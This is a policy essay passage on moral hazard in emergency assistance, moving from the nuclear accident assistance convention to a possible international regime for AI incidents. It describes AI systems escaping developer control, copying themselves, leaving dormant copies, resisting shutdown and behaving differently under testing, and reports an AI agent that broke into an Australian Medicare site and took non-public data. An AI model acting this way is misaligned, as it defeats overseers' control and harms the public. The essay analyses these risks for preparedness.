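A state that opts out of the liability terms probably can't claim their protection for its own teams abroad, because under the general law of treaties, a state that reserves the right not to apply a clause usually can't insist that others apply it. France has opted out and Ukraine hasn't, so a French team in Ukraine might lack the protection that a German team would have. The United States removed any doubt in its own case by declaring that it will match every other party's opt-out. This gives a state like France some reason to accept the liability terms, since French teams might work in America, but it puts little pressure on a state that is unlikely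 to send a team there.

States can opt out of other terms too. About 20 have rejected all the detailed rules that protect foreign teams from arrest, lawsuits and taxes. About three dozen, including China, Russia and the United States, don't let another party take them to arbitration or the International Court of Justice without their agreement. If one of them refused to pay a helper's bill, the helper might only be able to negotiate.

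### A damaged warehouse and a lost robot

Suppose a team spends $2 million on wages, travel and supplies helping after a reactor accident. One of its trucks knocks down part of a private warehouse, causing $500,000 of damage. The team also sends a $1 million robot into the reactor building and can't get it out.

If neither state has opted out, the requesting state handles the warehouse owner's claim and pays for the robot, even if the help was free. If it has rejected the liability terms, those two losses stay with the assisting state, assuming the warehouse owner can recover the money from it:

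| | Requesting state pays | Assisting state pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Free help, no opt-out** | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| **Charged help, no opt-out** | $3.5 million | nothing |
| **Free help, full opt-out** | nothing | $3.5 million |
| **Charged help, full opt-out** | $2 million | $1.5 million |

So "free" help may still cost the requesting state $1.5 million, and a full opt-out moves that sum to the helper.

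If the requesting state had opted out only for gross negligence, the result would depend on how careless the driver was. The warehouse claim would stay with the requesting state if the driver had misjudged a corner, but would probably move to the assisting state if the driver had been drunk. The requesting state would still pay for the robot unless gross negligence had caused that loss too. If the driver had hit the warehouse on purpose, the assisting state would not be protected from the claim even without an opt-out.

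The last two rows of the table are less certain than the first two. Because the convention has separate rules on immunity, the warehouse owner might be unable to sue the team and could end up paying for the wall. The assisting state might argue that the robot was a mission expense, which the requesting state must repay under Article 7 even though it opted out of Article 10. The text doesn't settle either point. The two governments can avoid the problem by agreeing on their own liability terms, but they would have to negotiate them during the emergency.

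### Whether the terms weaken prevention

These terms should create little moral hazard. A government that neglects its reactors can't be sure that anyone will help, and it may have to pay for any help it gets. The convention also doesn't cover the main costs of an accident, such as lost homes, farmland and electricity.

In the running example, spending 6 on prevention halves a 20% risk of losing 100. Suppose a foreign team could reduce the damage to 70 at a cost of 10. If the state has to pay for the team, a disaster costs it 80 in total, and prevention saves it 8 on average, compared with 10 without foreign help. Prevention is worth less because the team makes disasters less damaging. This isn't moral hazard, because the state still bears the whole cost.

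If the team is free, a disaster costs the state 70 and prevention saves it 7, so the state still invests. It would wrongly skip only measures that cost between 7 and 8. Relief that covered half the damage did much more harm.

Governments also have little reason to exaggerate an emergency when they are charged for help. Most of the help is specialists and equipment, which are harder to misuse than cash.

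But the liability terms could create moral hazard among the helpers. An assisting state that doesn't pay for its team's mistakes has less reason to train the team well or replace a careless leader. The opt-out for gross negligence removes this protection in the worst cases but keeps it for honest mistakes, so it is easier to defend than a full opt-out.

These conclusions about incentives are inferences from the convention's text. Nobody has compared reactor safety in countries that joined it and countries that didn't, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret because countries choose whether to join.

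### Whether the terms deter poor states

A poor state might hesitate to accept help if it has to cover an unknown bill and unlimited claims. Suppose a foreign team could prevent $3 million of harm from a lost radioactive source. The team charges $1 million and has a 2% chance of causing an accident that leads to $50 million in claims. Those claims would cost $1 million on average, so the help is still worth $1 million more than it costs. But a government that couldn't pay $50 million might reasonably refuse the help.

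Asking for help doesn't commit a state to accepting it, though. Helpers must state their terms when they reply, so the requesting state can compare offers and turn them all down. A government that fears the liability terms can also opt out of them when it joins the convention, as Bolivia, Cambodia and Nicaragua did. The helper then takes on the risk and may refuse to come or charge more. A poor state therefore has to choose between accepting liability it may not be able to afford and making others less willing to help.

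The clauses on developing countries could solve the problem only if assisting states use them generously. A fund to insure foreign teams would be more reliable, but the treaty doesn't provide one.

### The response network

The convention had 131 parties by 2026, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. They are 127 states and four international organisations, including the World Health Organization. Kyrgyzstan joined in September 2025. Most of the states have no nuclear power plants, but they have hospitals and factories that use radioactive materials. Joining places little burden on them because they never have to send help.

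Parties must tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could provide and on what financial terms. The main way to do this is through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), which grew out of a network the IAEA set up in 2000. RANET had 30 members in 2016 and 43 by March 2024, according to Gulf Today (2024). Even if all 43 are parties to the convention, they make up only about a third of its 127 parties. The other parties may have informed the IAEA another way, and many probably have little to offer.

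Registering doesn't create a duty to help either, as the network's handbook, IAEA (2018), makes clear. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has registered radiation surveys and medical support but must still approve each use of them.

When a request arrives, the IAEA's emergency centre checks which members have the right specialists and asks whether those specialists are available. If the situation is unclear, the centre can first send a small team to assess it, which gives helpers an independent check on the request. The IAEA, the requesting state and the assisting states then agree on a written plan that covers tasks, leadership and money.

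The handbook includes a model plan for an imaginary country where radioactive contamination has exposed the public. The IAEA pays to send the teams. Three states help for free, while a fourth offers free remote advice but charges for any specialised hospital treatment. The requesting state provides local transport and translators. Article 10 of the convention governs any claims.

The model plan suggests that the IAEA regards free help as normal, at least for small missions. If so, the duty to repay does less to discourage carelessness than the convention's text implies. But few governments would run a nuclear plant carelessly to save the cost of such a mission. The plan lists 15 people for nine days, which would cost $270,000 at $2,000 per person per day.

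Assisting states also carry some risk under the network's rules. They must insure the people and equipment they send or accept the financial liability themselves, without giving up their rights under Article 10. The IAEA accepts no liability for the people or equipment. An assisting state may therefore need insurance even for losses that the requesting state is supposed to repay, in case that state has opted out or cannot pay.

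### What states have asked for

It is hard to tell how often states have invoked the convention. The IAEA gives its report on each mission only to the governments involved unless they agree to share it more widely. The agency can also help countries under its own founding statute, so a mission doesn't necessarily mean that a state invoked the convention.

Most of the known cases involve medical or industrial radiation, not reactors. Panama invoked the convention in 2001 after 28 cancer patients received overdoses of radiotherapy. Chile did so after a construction worker picked up a radioactive source in December 2005. The worker was later treated in a French military hospital. According to the IAEA, past help has included finding lost or stolen sources, estimating people's radiation doses and giving medical advice.

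In such cases the relevant preventive measures, such as a locked store and an accurate register of sources, are often cheap. Under the threshold worked out earlier, help would discourage them only if it covered most of the loss. The cases therefore give little reason to fear moral hazard, although they are too few and too poorly documented to rule it out.

Japan didn't ask for help under the convention after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Japan is rich, and it hadn't opted out of the liability terms. It instead received a lot of help directly from foreign governments and companies. RANET also had little to offer for the reactors themselves, because the IAEA didn't add a category for on-site help at nuclear installations until 2013.

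A country can get help without joining the convention. A photograph published by the IAEA (2016) shows a Mexican team from the network in October 2010 inspecting a caesium source, of a kind used to treat cancer, that had been recovered in Honduras. Honduras isn't on the list of parties. The convention's main benefit may therefore be settling the liability rules beforehand, more than making help available. A quarter of the states have changed those rules, which reduces that benefit.

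### Politics and the war in Ukraine

The convention does little to stop governments from favouring their allies. A state can decline a request without giving a reason. Saudi Arabia has declared that it isn't obliged to let foreign teams cross its territory unless it has diplomatic relations with the states concerned. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria stated that joining didn't mean recognising Israel, and Israel answered Iraq and Saudi Arabia by promising to treat them the same way.

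Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many foreign governments have donated radiation monitors, generators and other equipment for Ukraine's nuclear sites, or given the IAEA money to buy them. The IAEA says its director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke about the convention's role in relation to those sites at a meeting of national emergency authorities in 2022. But some of the help also fell within the agency's ordinary work, so it isn't clear how much formally came under the convention.

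Donors gave this equipment free, as Article 7 allows. Moral hazard is hardly a concern here, since the danger came from an invasion rather than poor maintenance. Political sympathy probably made donors more generous, but Ukraine also had an obvious need, so its case can't show how they would treat an equally endangered country they sympathized with less.

The war also exposed a problem with Article 3, under which the requesting state directs the work on its territory. Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. The IAEA has kept staff there since September 2022, but they can work only with Russia's cooperation. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the convention, but it has no provision on how a state can direct emergency work at a plant that another state's army controls.

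## Is moral hazard a serious worry for catastrophic AI incidents?

As of December 2026, states don't appear to have an international arrangement for helping one another contain and recover from serious AI incidents. The nuclear convention would apply only if an AI incident caused a radiation emergency. Nobody can yet observe whether a promise of help makes governments or AI companies careless, so the evidence has to come from theory, insurance and a few early incidents.

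### What a state might need help with

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They are mainly concerned that an AI system could give someone the knowledge to build a weapon of mass destruction, or that it could escape its developer's control, acquire resources and copy itself. They would expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

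The help a state needs would depend on whether the AI system resists being stopped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other would end the incident. In an adversarial incident, the system works against the people trying to stop it, and might leave other machines with dormant copies of itself that start up again once the network is back.

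Zhang and colleagues describe several emergency measures for use within one country, such as calling in outside experts and cutting off a system's access to computers. States could offer much the same help across borders:

- Forensic experts could read a system's logs and work out whether an AI agent caused the damage.
- Threat information, such as the flaw an agent used to break in, would let other states fix the same flaw.
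- Data centres abroad could shut off machines on which copies of an escaped system were running.
- Spare computing capacity could keep hospitals and payments working while a government shut down its own machines.
- Engineers and equipment could help restore power and communications afterwards.

It is less clear when a state should ask for help. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

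Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* with eight criteria, which they applied to ten incidents. Five incidents called for international coordination, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI. Two called only for shared information or extra capacity, and three didn't call for any international response. They chose the incidents to cover different risks, so these numbers don't show how often states would need help.

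### What states have agreed so far

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, ended with calls for a global governance system, but Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentions no plan for emergencies. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the declarations from earlier AI summits and China's 2025 action plan aren't binding.

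A UN process on cybersecurity comes closer. At its first full meeting, in July 2026, governments discussed a directory of national contacts and ways to strengthen countries' cyber skills, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A directory helps a government find whom to call but doesn't commit anyone to help. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes joint responses to AI misuse modelled on a treaty against cybercrime, which would help police more than engineers.

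### When the developer takes the risk and the state asks for help

The government responsible for maintaining flood walls is also the one that requests relief after a flood. With AI, a company usually decides how much to spend on safety, while a government would request the assistance. The prospect of assistance could still weaken prevention, because the government decides how strictly to regulate the company and could be less strict if it expects help.

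In the running example, a disaster has a 20% chance of costing the country 100, and spending 6 on prevention halves that chance. Suppose the danger comes from an AI developer that could pay at most 30 in damages before going bankrupt. Prevention saves the developer only 3 on average, so it won't spend the 6 voluntarily. Its government should require it to, because prevention saves the country as a whole 10 on average.

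If other states would cover half the country's loss, prevention saves the country only 5, so the rule is no longer worth its cost. The promise of relief has weakened prevention even though nobody offered the developer anything. A smaller share might have the same effect if the government also worries that strict rules would slow its companies down.

A government might also put off replacing its own old software and systems that anyone can reach over the internet if it expected foreign experts to clean up after a breach. Replacing them is expensive, but keeping them makes attacks by AI agents easier.

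### Uncertain causes and suspicious requests

Anyone can check whether an earthquake happened, but after an AI incident the best evidence may be in logs that only the developer holds. The first question in the framework by Gomez and colleagues is whether AI caused the harm. In a case of psychological harm to chatbot users, they found that this question couldn't be answered for single conversations. Rerunning the system may not settle it either because, as Somani and colleagues note, models may behave differently in tests.

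A government whose neglected payment system collapsed could blame an AI agent to get free help and avoid criticism at home. It might also sincerely believe that an AI agent was responsible. If it knew otherwise, its claim would be exaggeration, not moral hazard.

Governments could also use requests for help to obtain a rival's technology. Responders searching for copies of an escaped AI system might want the developer's monitoring tools, or even the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A government could cite an emergency to demand these from a rival country's company. It could also accuse the company of causing the incident and treat a refusal to hand over its logs as proof.

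Outright theft by this route seems unlikely, because a company could refuse if it suspected theft. More likely, rivals would distrust genuine requests. The government asking for help would also distrust its rivals, since foreign experts who inspect a damaged network learn how it works. It might then keep quiet about an incident it couldn't handle alone, much as some governments avoid asking for help with droughts. These are guesses about how states would behave, because there is no assistance regime for AI incidents that they could abuse.

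### Why help would leave most of the loss uncovered

Foreign help can't reverse the worst outcomes. Gruetzemacher sets aside a class of incidents in which people can't regain control, so only preparation beforehand can help. Even when people can regain control, they may have to shut down networks or power stations to do it, which could kill people and interrupt food supplies. A government that expected foreign engineers to arrive would still have good reason to fear such an incident if it cared about its people or staying in power.

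Most emergency help in a catastrophic AI incident would reduce the damage instead of paying for it. The requesting state would ignore only the cost of sending the help, as with a free foreign team at a damaged reactor, and that cost is tiny compared with a catastrophe. Such help creates much less moral hazard than a promise to pay half the damage.

The prospect of assistance could even make governments act sooner. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. A government with borrowed computers ready to run its hospitals could disconnect its own on the first day of an incident, when there might still be few copies of the AI system to find.

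Developers also have their own reasons to be careful, since a serious accident could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons why AI developers may still take too little care. A company can't lose more than it owns. The companies are racing for market share, and each pays in full for safety research that its competitors can use. One company's accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible bears only part of that loss. These are reasons to worry about AI safety, but they would exist even if nobody expected a rescue, so they don't justify withholding help.

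### Losses that fall abroad

An AI system can cause damage in countries far from its developer. Suppose only 40 of the 100 loss falls in the developer's home state. Prevention now saves the home state 10% of 40, or 4, but still costs it 6, so it underinvests even though nobody has offered to rescue it.

It might seem to follow that rescue can do no further harm. That is true of the measure costing 6, which the state has already rejected, but not of cheaper ones. In this table, relief covers half of the home state's own loss:

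| | Prevention saves the home state | Worth paying 6? | Worth paying 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All losses at home, no relief** | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **All losses at home, half relief** | 5 | No | Yes |
| **40 at home, no relief** | 4 | No | Yes |
| **40 at home, half relief** | 2 | No | No |

When some of the losses from an incident fall abroad, a state that ignores them has less reason to invest in prevention, and less relief is enough to remove that reason. Suppose prevention costs *C* and avoids an average loss of *B* across all countries, of which a share *h* falls at home. Relief then discourages prevention once it covers more than 1 − *C*/(*hB*) of the home state's loss. For a measure that costs 3 and avoids an average loss of 10, that threshold is 70% if all the losses fall at home but only 25% if 40% of them do.

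Foreign losses are the bigger problem in this example, though. Because of them, the state would not take the more expensive measure even without relief, so ending relief would not change that decision. How much foreign losses matter in reality depends on *h*, which nobody knows for AI. An incident that began in a company's own data centres might do most of its damage nearby, while one that spread through widely used software could do most of it abroad.

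The state that asks for help may also have no control over the developer. If an American system damaged Australian hospitals, Australia would make the request, but American officials would have had more say over how the developer trained the system. Promising to help Australia would give American regulators no new reason to be less strict. The main risk would be that Australia would spend less on protecting its hospitals' computers.

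### What insurance does to care

Companies that buy insurance already face a similar problem, and Trout examines when insurance makes them safer. An insurer can encourage care by charging risky companies more, inspecting them or refusing to cover those that ignore its safety rules. Insurance reduces harm if these measures lower risk more than moral hazard raises it.

Consider the developer that can pay at most 30. Suppose an insurer would cover the full loss of 100, either at a flat premium of 15 or at a premium equal to the average loss. The table shows the developer's expected cost, including the 6 for prevention if it pays for it:

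| | No prevention | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| **Uninsured** | 6 | 9 |
| **Flat premium** | 15 | 21 |
| **Premium that follows the risk** | 20 | 16 |

The developer invests only if its premium follows the risk. With a flat premium, prevention saves it nothing, so it would skip even a measure costing 2 that it would have taken without insurance. The developer pays least if it stays uninsured, because victims would bear most of the loss, so it would buy this insurance only if the law required it.

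This fits Trout's conclusion that insurance could make AI developers more careful but probably won't unless governments step in. Trout prefers a law requiring insurance for catastrophic risks, designed so that one specialised insurer covers the few largest developers. Ideally, the developers would own the insurer jointly. They would then pay for one another's accidents, which should give them a reason to check one another's safety.

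The evidence comes from other industries and economic theory, because there is little record of AI developers insuring against catastrophes. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for research into safer methods, but at other times they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

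An assisting state usually has none of an insurer's tools for making a foreign developer safer, so its promise of help could create moral hazard that nothing offsets. Trout lists expected government bailouts among the things that already make companies less careful. If foreign help made it cheaper for a government to bail out its own developer, that developer could also become somewhat less careful.

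### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent hacked a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

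Australia's government heard nothing until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

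Emails and text messages released in parliament show where the time went:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| **From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it** | up to 54 |
| **From that record to OpenAI's email to the government** | at least 29 |
| **From the email to the prime minister's office** | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency that runs Medicare took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

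The delay may have been more dangerous than the breach. According to OpenAI's email, its agent had found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without an account or password. Anyone else who discovered the flaw could presumably have used it for almost three months, while the people who could fix it did not know about it.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures weren't designed for incidents like this, and recommended considering compulsory reporting within a fixed time.

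A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. New York's AI law, for example, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours of recording it, the prime minister's office would have heard at least 26 days sooner, but perhaps still about 66 days after the breach. Most of that time passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, so faster detection could have saved more time than faster reporting.

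Existing rules might not have required a report. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's AI safety law mostly require companies to report an incident only if harm has occurred. Under the California law, even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A quiet break-in that exposed no patients' records could easily fall outside these rules.

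### Whether late reporting is the larger problem

Late reporting looks like the more urgent problem for now. It has already happened, while moral hazard between states requires a promise of rescue that nobody has made. Nothing in Information Age's timeline suggests that OpenAI or the Australian government were careless because they expected foreign help. PM&C points to commercial pressure on companies to develop powerful systems quickly, which is enough to explain weak precautions.

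Late reporting would also make help less useful, because nobody can send experts to an incident they don't know about. If reporting incidents brought useful help, companies and governments would have more reason to report them, though they might also take slightly less care to prevent them.

Punishment has a similar double effect. Australia plans to fine companies that are slow to notify the government, and its reviewers also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. The fines encourage a company to report, but the proposed crime could make it afraid to report harm that the government might never discover. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU tries to reduce this fear in its code of practice for AI companies by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

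The Medicare case doesn't show which problem is larger. It involved one company and did little direct damage, whereas a catastrophe that shut down hospitals would be obvious within hours. Late reporting matters most when an incident goes unnoticed at first, as when someone steals a model's weights. The case also became public because OpenAI eventually disclosed it, so it isn't evidence about companies that never report. PM&C mentions comparable incidents outside Australia that OpenAI and another developer, Anthropic, later disclosed. The Medicare breach was therefore not the only such incident, but these examples don't show how common long delays are.

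### What evidence would settle it

Researchers would need four dates for each of many incidents: when it began, when the developer noticed it, when a government learned of it, and when help would have come too late. If governments usually learned in time, late reporting would matter less than the Medicare case suggests. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Australia plans to introduce legislation that year, so researchers could compare delays before and after. They couldn't rely on the number of reports, which might rise because companies were reporting more of their incidents or because more incidents were happening. Outside auditors would have to search a random sample of companies' logs for unreported incidents.

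Moral hazard will be hard to measure. If states create an emergency assistance regime for AI incidents, researchers could check whether members then relax their rules for developers or delay replacing old government computers more than states that join later. They should count specific measures, such as safety tests and backup systems, rather than safety spending, because a company can relabel ordinary spending as safety spending. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the states that join first might be those most worried about AI.

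A refusal to help would be especially informative about moral hazard, as Russia's default was for IMF lending. Suppose the regime turned down a state that had neglected its precautions. If other members then tightened their rules, they had probably been counting on rescue. If they changed nothing, either they had never relied on it or they expected better treatment themselves. Insurance premiums could help distinguish these explanations. If the refusal made insurers stop expecting rescues to limit their losses, they should charge more to cover developers in the other member states.

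## What safeguards would an AI assistance regime need?

An international scheme for AI emergencies would have to borrow most of its rules, because nobody has run one. The nearest working model is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that European governments can call on after a serious cyber incident. The Reserve helps whether a criminal, a software fault or an AI agent caused the incident, so a French hospital could already qualify if an AI agent broke into its systems.

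### How the EU Cybersecurity Reserve works

Under the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), national cyber authorities, a few approved countries outside the EU, and the team that protects the EU's own institutions can ask the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for help. According to ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the Reserve, a hospital can't apply itself, so its government applies and then chooses which hospitals or other critical services the Reserve's firms will work for.

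A request must describe the disruption, the help needed and what the government has already done, because a government that makes no effort of its own doesn't qualify. ENISA has to answer EU members within 48 hours. It considers how severe the incident is, how important the affected service is, whether the incident could spread to other countries and how much the government is doing to help itself. If two requests rank equally, an EU member takes priority over a non-member.

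The EU budget provides €36 million over three years, or less than half a million euros a year per member state. By June 2026 this money was keeping 47 firms available, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Organizations in Case of Cyber-Attacks*.

The Reserve has only a short track record so far. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists help with four incidents in 2025, three under an older programme and one under the Reserve. The Reserve case was presumably in Moldova, where its firms first went to work in September 2025, the month of the country's elections. ENISA used an emergency procedure to hire the firms because the normal time limits would have delayed the help.

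The Reserve became fully operational at the start of 2026. A Europe-wide exercise that year, which simulated attacks on ports and railways, was the first in its series to rehearse calling on it, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. How often governments have called on it for real incidents since then isn't public.

### Getting states to prepare

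An AI assistance regime could require its members to prepare. Hospitals might have to show that they can work offline for several days and that they keep backups an intruder can't reach. Members might also have to make AI developers on their territory keep logs and report incidents.

The EU already requires something like this of non-EU countries, which must describe their preparations before they receive any help from the Reserve. The European Commission reviews those preparations at least once a year, but it is hard to tell how strict the review is. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026), which recommended admitting Ukraine, discusses the war and EU foreign policy at length but says only that Ukraine's preparations are adequate. The details may be too sensitive to publish because they would show attackers where the gaps are.

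Minimum standards could shut out the countries that can least afford to meet them, so the regime would also need to help pay for prevention. The EU pays up to half the cost of equipping a national centre that detects cyberattacks, and up to 75% when at least three countries equip a joint one. A country that takes the money for a national centre must link it to a joint one within two years, or it gets no more funding until it does.

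The Reserve also funds prevention, because firms can use the time they had promised for emergencies on tests and training if governments don't need it. Of the 145 services that ENISA delivered in 2025 under the Reserve and the older programme, 129 were for preparation. More than half of those were penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ENISA's figures cover the number of services and how satisfied governments were, but not whether anyone fixed the weaknesses. Some governments might have paid for the same tests themselves anyway.

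After an incident, the regime could bill the developer responsible. The United States does this with oil spills, where a 1990 law allows a federal fund to pay for urgent clean-up and then seek the money from the polluter. However, tracing an AI agent to its developer is usually harder than tracing oil on a beach to its owner, and the developer may be in a country that won't enforce the bill. Members would have to agree in advance to enforce one another's bills.

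Billing also gives a developer no extra reason to be careful if the damage alone would bankrupt it. The developer in the previous section could pay at most 30 after causing a loss of 100. If the helpers add a bill of 10, it still pays 30, so it gains no more from prevention than before. If the helpers and victims divide the 30 in proportion to their claims, the helpers get about 2.7, all of which would otherwise have gone to the victims. Cost recovery works better against a company that could pay the full 110, or if developers have to buy insurance or pay into a fund beforehand.

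A developer that fears a large bill may also hide an incident. The regime could charge less for incidents reported within a day, although some careless companies would then pay too little.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Published thresholds make exaggeration easier to detect if they use quantities that others can check. Gomez and colleagues compare two existing sets. California's AI safety law has very high thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms have lower thresholds, such as more than 10% of users affected or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

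A comparable rule for hospitals might allow assistance only when at least a tenth of a country's emergency departments are turning patients away. The ambulance service could confirm that figure without relying on the health ministry.

The Reserve uses a different test for countries outside the EU, which qualify only if an incident exceeds their own capacity to respond. This directs help to those who need it most, but it also rewards neglect, because a state that never trained a response team reaches its limit sooner. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but could exclude a small, poor country in a crisis that a rich one would handle easily.

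The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested come from a taskforce at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. As Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, assessors first check AI's role and whether the incident falls outside the scheme, as a military one might. Three kinds of incident then call for an immediate response, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

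- An AI system has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen a model's weights.
- A developer has lost control of a system.

The developer that discovers a theft usually can't see what the thief does next, so waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late to prevent it. For other incidents, assessors consider how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it can be reversed. They can count incidents that share a cause together. A near miss can also justify an alert to other countries.

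These criteria would need changes before a regime could use them to decide who gets help. The question about AI's role comes before the immediate triggers, so a government that can't yet answer it might have to wait, although the criteria allow for different levels of confidence. A severe incident that stays within one country may also lead only to an alert. That could still be enough for a poor country with failing hospitals, since an alert can bring shared information and extra capacity.

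If the regime sends help before harm is visible, governments can more easily make false claims. Outsiders can't easily check a government's claim that it has lost control of an AI system, and a government could present several unrelated computer failures as one attack. Sending specialists and equipment instead of money limits what a government would gain from a false claim, but the regime would then have to guess in advance which ones countries will need.

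An independent team could also check the claim on site, as an IAEA team can after a radiation emergency. The Cyber Solidarity Act doesn't require such a visit, which would be hard to fit into 48 hours.

### Keeping politics out of the decision

ENISA decides on requests from EU members using the criteria in the law. For other countries, the Commission must also judge whether helping them is consistent with EU foreign policy. The Council, which represents the member governments, then authorises help for at most a year and can withdraw the authorisation if relations change.

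In 2025, Moldova became the first outside country with access, according to The Record. The European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) announced Ukraine's access in June 2026, about four weeks after the Commission had proposed it. Four weeks would be far too long for a country that applied only once its hospitals were failing.

The EU has therefore written a political preference into law. This is at least easier to challenge than a hidden one, and the Council must explain how it applied the criteria. To treat all its members equally, an AI assistance regime would have to leave out the foreign-policy test and pool its money in advance, but donors might contribute less if they had no say in who benefits.

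Career experts could make the first decision, but research on US flood relief suggests that this achieves little if politicians can overrule them. Good experts also need secure jobs. ENISA had only four permanent posts for this work in 2025, and it blames temporary contracts for high staff turnover and difficulty hiring senior people.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes rapid-response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. Allies already share intelligence, so this is probably the easiest way to start. But a state outside the alliance might get no team, which would build favouritism into the regime. The paper also suggests shared forensic facilities for poorer countries, which would reduce this problem if access didn't depend on alliances.

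Wilkinson and colleagues also propose drafting agreements now and keeping them ready for a crisis. An amendment to phase down certain refrigerant gases existed in draft for years before governments adopted it in 2016. An AI agreement could fix the main obligations in advance and include optional parts for different kinds of crisis. They would leave disputes over enforcement and cost-sharing until states are ready to bring the agreement into force. This would make the draft easier to finish, but governments might then have to settle who pays during an emergency, when a threat to charge a careless state is least believable. It would be better to put the cost shares in the draft.

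Publishing the reasons for every refusal would help outsiders detect favouritism, but it conflicts with confidentiality. ENISA says it can't disclose details of the Reserve's services or users, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. A regime could publish its decisions a year late and without names, but with only a handful of incidents a year, readers could probably work out which country each one concerned. An auditor sworn to secrecy could compare the cases and publish only a verdict on whether the regime had treated members equally.

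### Limiting what helpers can see

Anyone who repairs a hospital's network could also copy its records or learn how to break in later. The European Union therefore limits what the Reserve's firms and users may do with the information they exchange, and requires the firms to have secure systems. The firms must also pass a check on who controls them, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. An EU-based firm controlled from elsewhere can join only if the Reserve might otherwise lack the necessary expertise and the security risk is proportionate.

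An AI assistance regime would need a similar exception, because a model's developer usually knows most about it and will often be foreign. Both sides could still limit what they share. The developer could keep the model's weights and search its own logs for the requesting state, and an affected hospital could keep its patient records. Outside access could expire after a few days, with every command logged. These limits would slow the work, and a helper who sees only part of a network could miss a hidden copy of an AI system.

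An audit could later check whether the helpers had obeyed the limits and whether the government had told the truth. Users of the Reserve must report on the help they received within two months. ENISA can also review the incident, but only if the member states concerned agree, so a government can block an embarrassing review. A compulsory audit would prevent that but give governments another reason not to ask for help.

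### Why conditions can delay a call for help

Suppose a government notices a disturbance that has a 20% chance of spreading. If the government waits and the disturbance spreads, the delay adds 40 units of damage, so waiting adds 8 units on average. But waiting also gives the government an 80% chance of avoiding the conditions that come with help, such as an audit or a visit from foreign engineers. If it considers those conditions worse than 10 units of damage, waiting is the better choice.

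A government may delay asking for help even when the conditions are milder if some of the extra damage from waiting would fall on other countries. One solution is to attach the conditions to membership. If inspectors visit every two years whether or not a government has asked for help, it can't avoid them by delaying a request.

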